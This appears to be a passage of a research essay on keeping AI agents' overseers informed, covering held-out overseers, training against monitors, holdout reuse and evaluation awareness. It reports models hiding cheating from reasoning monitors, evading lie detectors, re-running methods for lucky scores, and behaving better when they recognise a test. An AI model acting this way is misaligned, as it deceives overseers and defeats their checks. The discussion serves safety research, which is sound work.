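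But the AI could learn to predict all the sensors, and then answer with whatever a person would conclude from the full set. It might notice the extra sensors, or learn enough about the developer's past behaviour to guess where they are. If it is unsure whether a sensor is there, it can work out what that sensor would show and allow for that as well. Predicting every sensor may be only a little harder than predicting one.

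The objection is weaker for an overseer that is properly held out. In the vault, the extra readings influence the person's labels, so training rewards the agent for taking them into account. A held-out overseer's judgements never affect the reward, so training gives the agent no direct reason to satisfy it. The objection then applies only if the agent wants to pass inspection for its own reasons or has learned a general habit of writing whatever a reader would accept.

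The Center also considers choosing sensors at random. A developer would install different sensors on different occasions and train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description. People could then have the model predict readings for many sensors that nobody had built. But all the training examples would involve real sensors, so given a description of one that doesn't exist, the model might predict what usually follows when someone types in a false description, which could be anything.

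The same shortcut is possible with simulated overseers. A designer could describe a hundred imaginary overseers, such as a night-shift engineer or a new trainee, and ask a language model what each would believe after reading the report. One model would be giving all hundred answers, so they wouldn't amount to a hundred separate held-out checks. GPT-5.4 also imitated a chess player poorly when prompted with a description of that player.

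### Choosing and guarding a held-out overseer

Diversity helps most when the held-out overseer differs from the one used in training in the weakness that the agent is likely to exploit. If the danger is that both models understand cryptic log lines, a model from another company is a weak choice. A model that knows less, a model fitted to a different group of people's answers, different questions, or a separate record of the facts would be more informative. Diversity may also be worth using in training, as the more varied customer in *LOGIGEN* suggests, but the developer can't then use those overseers for checking.

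Keeping overseers secret is easy, and it guards against an agent that could prepare for a specific check, for example by finding the test questions in a company's files. It doesn't protect against errors that the overseers share. Several held-out detectors became less useful even though the 8-billion-parameter model got no feedback from them.

Rotation means replacing the held-out overseer from time to time so that an agent or a developer can't adapt to any one overseer. A trick that works on one overseer may fail on the next. However, the supply of replacements is limited if nine models provide only two independent judgments. Developers who retrain whenever a check goes badly are selecting for agents that pass it, even if the overseer's scores never enter the reward.

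Real people are the only overseers in this list who provide $U$ itself, and using them is practical for some purposes. A developer would need roughly 300 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 7.5 points between the network's prediction and the volunteers' accuracy. Shu and colleagues collected 3,779 for those hints alone. Rare failures take much more reading to find. If one report in 1,000 badly misleads its reader, people would have to read about 3,000 random reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

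People also have to answer questions about the facts, not just say whether they are satisfied. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were fully held out, but only the benchmark's complete set of tests showed how many faulty programs they had approved. At the water plant, the equivalent check is to have someone walk over and look at the valve.

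## Does it help to use the measure only for evaluation?

A developer can go further than holding back one overseer by keeping every measure of understanding out of training. The agent trains only on its task, and the developer then measures how well overseers understand its work, using the result only to accept or discard the agent. This helps because nothing in training pushes the agent towards the measure's weak spots. But some of that pressure returns if the developer keeps training and testing new agents until one passes. The agent also gets no practice in keeping anyone informed.

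### Discarding agents instead of correcting them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the wider dispute, recounts an example Matt MacDermott used in March 2025 to argue for this restriction. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In the example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The test is also easy to fool, because a tiny change to a misaligned system that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

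Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 produce an aligned system, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce a misaligned system, and 90 of those pass too. A developer who discards every system that fails and tries another idea from the list therefore ends up with an aligned system half the time.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test and trains each system until it passes. For a misaligned system, the shortest way to pass is the tiny change that fools the test. All 900 misaligned systems then pass, as do the 100 aligned ones, so a system that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

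The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training will do, and it is right only if gaming the test is much easier than becoming aligned.

With $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test", Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is 9 in MacDermott's example, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become even odds.

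These numbers are arguably generous. If only 1% of attempts give an aligned system, and aligned systems are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a system that passes is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2%. Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. Seven tests of that strength would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance to 56%. But at the correlation that Kohli measured between language-model judges, seven judges are equivalent to only about two independent ones, which would raise the chance to only roughly 4%.

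### What rejection still selects for

Accepting or rejecting agents against a fixed threshold selects less strongly than best-of-$n$. If a fraction $p$ of all agents would pass, then any type of agent can be at most $1/p$ times as common among those that pass as among all agents. In MacDermott's example 18% pass, so no type becomes more than 5.6 times as common.

In the earlier example, one policy in 1,000 misled the overseer model well enough to outscore every ordinary policy, and a developer who kept the best of 1,000 chose a misleading policy 63% of the time. If the developer instead keeps the first policy to score in the top 10%, the chance of choosing a misleading one is only about 1%, however many policies fail first. Raising the threshold increases this risk, and at the top 0.1%, nearly every policy that passes is misleading.

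Rejecting agents that fail the test also can't remove those the test never detects. Suppose 40% of agents inform their overseers, 50% mislead them in ways the test always detects, and 10% mislead them in ways it never detects. If the developer discards every agent that fails, 80% of the remaining agents inform their overseers and 20% mislead them undetectably. The developer is better off, but the chance of ending up with an undetectably misleading agent has doubled from 10% to 20%.

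MacDermott's figure also depends on each attempt having an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned system. In practice, one company's attempts share staff, data and methods. In the extreme case, there's a 10% chance that all of its attempts would produce aligned systems and a 90% chance that none would. If the first system passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. That chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 1.2% if it comes on the third. A developer who keeps trying until a system passes will eventually get one, and it will be aligned in 10% of cases, which is no better than training on the test.

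Real attempts fall between these extremes. A string of failures is therefore evidence against the developer's whole approach, and a system that passes after them deserves less trust than its score alone would justify.

### Looking more than once

Retesting the same agent is worse than trying a new one. Suppose test results vary by chance, so that a misaligned agent has an independent 10% chance of passing each time.

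| Times each agent may take the test | Misaligned agents that pass at least once | Chance that a passing agent is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of an agent that a developer saves during training, has the same effect when the checkpoints differ by little more than noise.

Statisticians have studied a harder version of this problem, in which each new query to the data depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a system on 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions, and sees only each variant's overall score, not the questions. If every variant answers at random, the highest scorer will get about 54% by luck. The developer can get about 60% by reversing the answers of every variant that didn't score above 50%, then having all 100 vote on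 each question. With 500 variants, the highest scorer gets 55% and the vote gets 71%, although the vote would still get 50% on new questions.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that rations this information. It compares each result on the held-out data with the corresponding result on the training data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training figure back and learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the held-out figure with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

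The protection comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the answers. With a budget of $B$, a noise rate of $\sigma$ and $n$ held-out records, replacing one record changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most

$$e^{2B/(\sigma n)}$$

With 10,000 records, a noise rate of 0.02 and a budget of 100, the factor is about 2.7. A developer with half as many records would have to halve the budget or double the noise rate to keep the same guarantee.

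In the voting example, the false gain depends on the ratio of variants to questions, so 100 times as many variants would require 100 times as many questions to keep the gain the same size. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a computationally efficient method that needs data only in proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so 100 times as many queries require about 10 times as much data. The paper notes that no computationally efficient method can do much better on arbitrary queries of this kind. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests that analysts search for hypotheses on one set of data, using these methods if they like, and confirm them on another set before publication.

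A developer could run a similar scheme with people as the held-out data, learning only whether their understanding matched the overseer model's prediction to within a few points. However, Thresholdout protects against overfitting to one sample. If the held-out overseers are models that can all decode "DV-3: 1", the score is wrong for a reason unrelated to sampling, and adding noise or limiting access to the held-out data won't correct it.

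### A score to improve and a test to keep

In a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner carefully separated the benchmarks used to develop training methods from the one used only to evaluate them. They had AI agents invent methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents could try one method after another and see how each scored on three to five benchmarks for the fault in question, but they never saw the result on a further held-out benchmark.

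From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. They then tested it with Petri, an audit in which another language model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. They explain that the held-out benchmark became a validation set because they had used it to choose a method, so only Petri was a true test. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation.

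Chen and colleagues also point out that the best score from the search was the highest of roughly 150, so luck had inflated it. Their benchmarks averaged around 200 questions. If 150 equally good methods scored near 50% on one such benchmark, the highest score would be about 9 points too high by chance. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

The voting example shows that agents can overfit a benchmark using only their scores, so the argument that they cannot overfit to questions they never see is too strong. Some agents in the study had worked this out. The study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These lucky re-runs were the only form of cheating that ever worked, although just one of them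 reached the top three for its fault.

The study also used an accept-or-reject test, which disqualified a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. One of these abilities was following precise instructions, which the study measured with 200 prompts. That score fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because with so few prompts the test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An accept-or-reject test of overseers' understanding with 200 questions could miss a similar loss.

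In a later experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, this time by optimising the Petri score directly. The score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was now the target, it could no longer serve as a held-out test.

### From loss term to alarm

"Evaluation only" covers a range of practices, which differ in how much the measure feeds back into the agents a developer ends up with.

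| Use of the measure | What follows a bad reading | How often it feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Loss term | Training adjusts the agent automatically | With every report in training |
| Model selection | The developer builds on whichever method scored best | One score per training run |
| Accept or reject | The developer discards the agent and tries again | One yes or no per training run |
| Diagnosis | People look for the cause and change the training | A few times per project |
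| Alarm | The developer stops and rethinks the whole approach | Perhaps once |

Each use in the table exerts less pressure than the one above it, but only the alarm exerts almost none, and a measure is useless if nobody ever acts on it. Some safety researchers would therefore train on almost none of their measures, use a few to choose between methods, and keep the best ones for the alarm.

How much it helps to use the measure only for diagnosis depends heavily on what the developer does next. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the fault in general terms, turning the description into a principle, and training on that instead of the detector's score. At the water plant, if the developer found that overseers kept missing the status line, they could teach the agent to begin its reports with anything that might be a reason to stop the job. This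 gives the agent less help in finding another code that the overseer model happens to understand. But if the developer repeats the cycle until the score is good, they are selecting models by the measure again.

### Should anyone train on the tools of inspection?

People have long debated the same trade-off for interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on them "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule, from March 2025, is to train only on a system's final output, never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. Breaking the rule teaches the system to hide its thinking, so the developer can no longer rely on the tool to reveal the problem.

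An understanding penalty is calculated only from what the overseer would see, so this rule, taken literally, usually allows it. But the reason for the rule still applies, because a developer who has used an overseer model in training can't learn much from that model's verdict afterwards. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, extends this reasoning to judges of final outputs, objecting that optimising against them rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

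The experiments so far support caution about training on such measures more than a ban on it. In an OpenAI study, a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped mentioning it. Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, so hiding the intention was easier than giving up cheating. FAR, a research organisation, trained models with lie detectors that read their internal activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning taught the models to evade it, and they lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept the model close to its honest starting point.

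*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also discusses a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that predicts when such training does damage. They compare the part of the reward that depends on a model's reasoning with the part that depends on its output. Training made the reasoning less useful to monitors when the two parts conflicted. By analogy, the understanding penalty at the water plant fits well enough with the task reward while the overseer lets the work continue, but the two conflict when an informed overseer would halt the job, which is when the report matters most.

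Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, so developers should test which proxies are safe to use. He is less worried about training against a probe of the model's activations if the probe stays frozen, because a developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. He worries more about retraining the probe throughout training, because the model may end up with nothing that any probe can detect.

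Bronson Schoen replied that the main thing is to have a detector that training hasn't compromised, and predicted that companies would adopt any useful technique without checking whether they still had one. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, has similarly argued for keeping at least one test out of training. Nanda's new probe is itself a kind of held-out test, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They disagree about whether the probe would still work and who has to show that it does. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that a near-zero reading from a monitor used in training didn't show whether cheating had stopped, and call for a separate check on behaviour.

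Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about today's language models but defends a different design. He argues that human compassion works a little like an interpretability tool connected to a reward. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the reward depends on something inside their model of the world. They can't easily escape the feeling by believing something false, because in his account the reward changes what they want, while the brain updates their beliefs separately, based on what they observe.

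About a week after publishing this, he added a correction. Separating beliefs from desires stops training from directly building a plan to deceive people without setting off the alarm, but if a system already has such a plan and happens to carry it out, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Language models don't have this separation anyway, so the defence doesn't apply to the agents that would be trained with an understanding penalty today.

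### When training on the measure wins

Bayes' rule also shows when MacDermott's advice is wrong. Training on a measure lowers its likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the share of systems that are aligned. In his example, suppose that every system passes the test after training on it, so the test becomes worthless and its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1. If the same training raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, the developer does better than the 50% it would get by using the test only to reject systems. If the share rises only to 30%, rejection is better. In general, training on the measure is the better choice when it improves the starting odds of alignment by a larger factor than it reduces the likelihood ratio.

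Both factors are uncertain for an understanding penalty, but there's some evidence about the first. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, training on a simulator of human decisions made people better at recognising AI-written posts, though by less than the simulator predicted.

Retraining until an agent passes is also expensive. With an 18% pass rate, a developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one agent that passes, and has a 55% chance of getting none in three runs. A company that has spent its budget on three failures will be tempted to deploy one of them anyway, and a system that failed MacDermott's test has only a 1.2% chance of being aligned. If the company was always going to deploy the first system it trained, keeping the measure out of training had no benefit, because the company ignored the warning it gave.

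As a compromise, a developer might train on the measure early and then stop, because a weak early version of an agent may be unable to game a measure that a later version could game easily. This works only if the good habits survive the rest of training, and later stages could undo them if the task reward still favours silence.

### An agent that never learns to inform

A test can pick out an agent that keeps people informed only if training sometimes produces one. At the water plant, staying silent about the drain valve always earns the most task reward, so without a penalty, training pushes every agent towards silence. If one agent in 1,000 still reports the valve, and the test is right 90% of the time, an agent that passes has less than a 1% chance of being one that reports.

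The developer therefore needs something else to train the agent on, such as examples of good reports written by engineers, or a different and weaker measure of understanding. The weaker measure could be gamed in all the ways described earlier. Keeping the stronger measure for evaluation would at least give the developer a chance of noticing, provided the same gaming didn't work on both.

### Agents that suspect a test

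An evaluation is informative only if the agent behaves the same way after it ends. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. This awareness includes recognising tests.

Showing that a model recognises a test doesn't show that it behaves differently as a result. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema found little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or of whether they were better or worse.

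Two other results suggest that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in a setting designed to tempt them into cheating. Telling the models, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one setting, and peralice calls it very tentative.

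*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The line that peralice added also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may be why it had such an effect.

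An agent that correctly guesses the purpose of an understanding test can write clear reports while someone is checking what overseers know, then go back to cryptic status lines afterwards. In MacDermott's example, if half of the misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well for its duration, a system that passes has only a 15% chance of being aligned. If 90% recognise it, the chance is 10% and the test is worthless. Repeatedly rejecting systems that fail makes this worse, because it keeps the systems that recognise the test.

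A developer can make the test harder to recognise by drawing it from ordinary work. Someone could wait until the night shift at the water plant is over, then ask the engineer whether the drain valve had been open. The agent would have written its report during ordinary use, before anyone asked. The drawback is that the check comes after the shift, when an uninformed engineer may already have let the schedule run. The developer would also have to keep the answers out of the data it uses to train its next agent.
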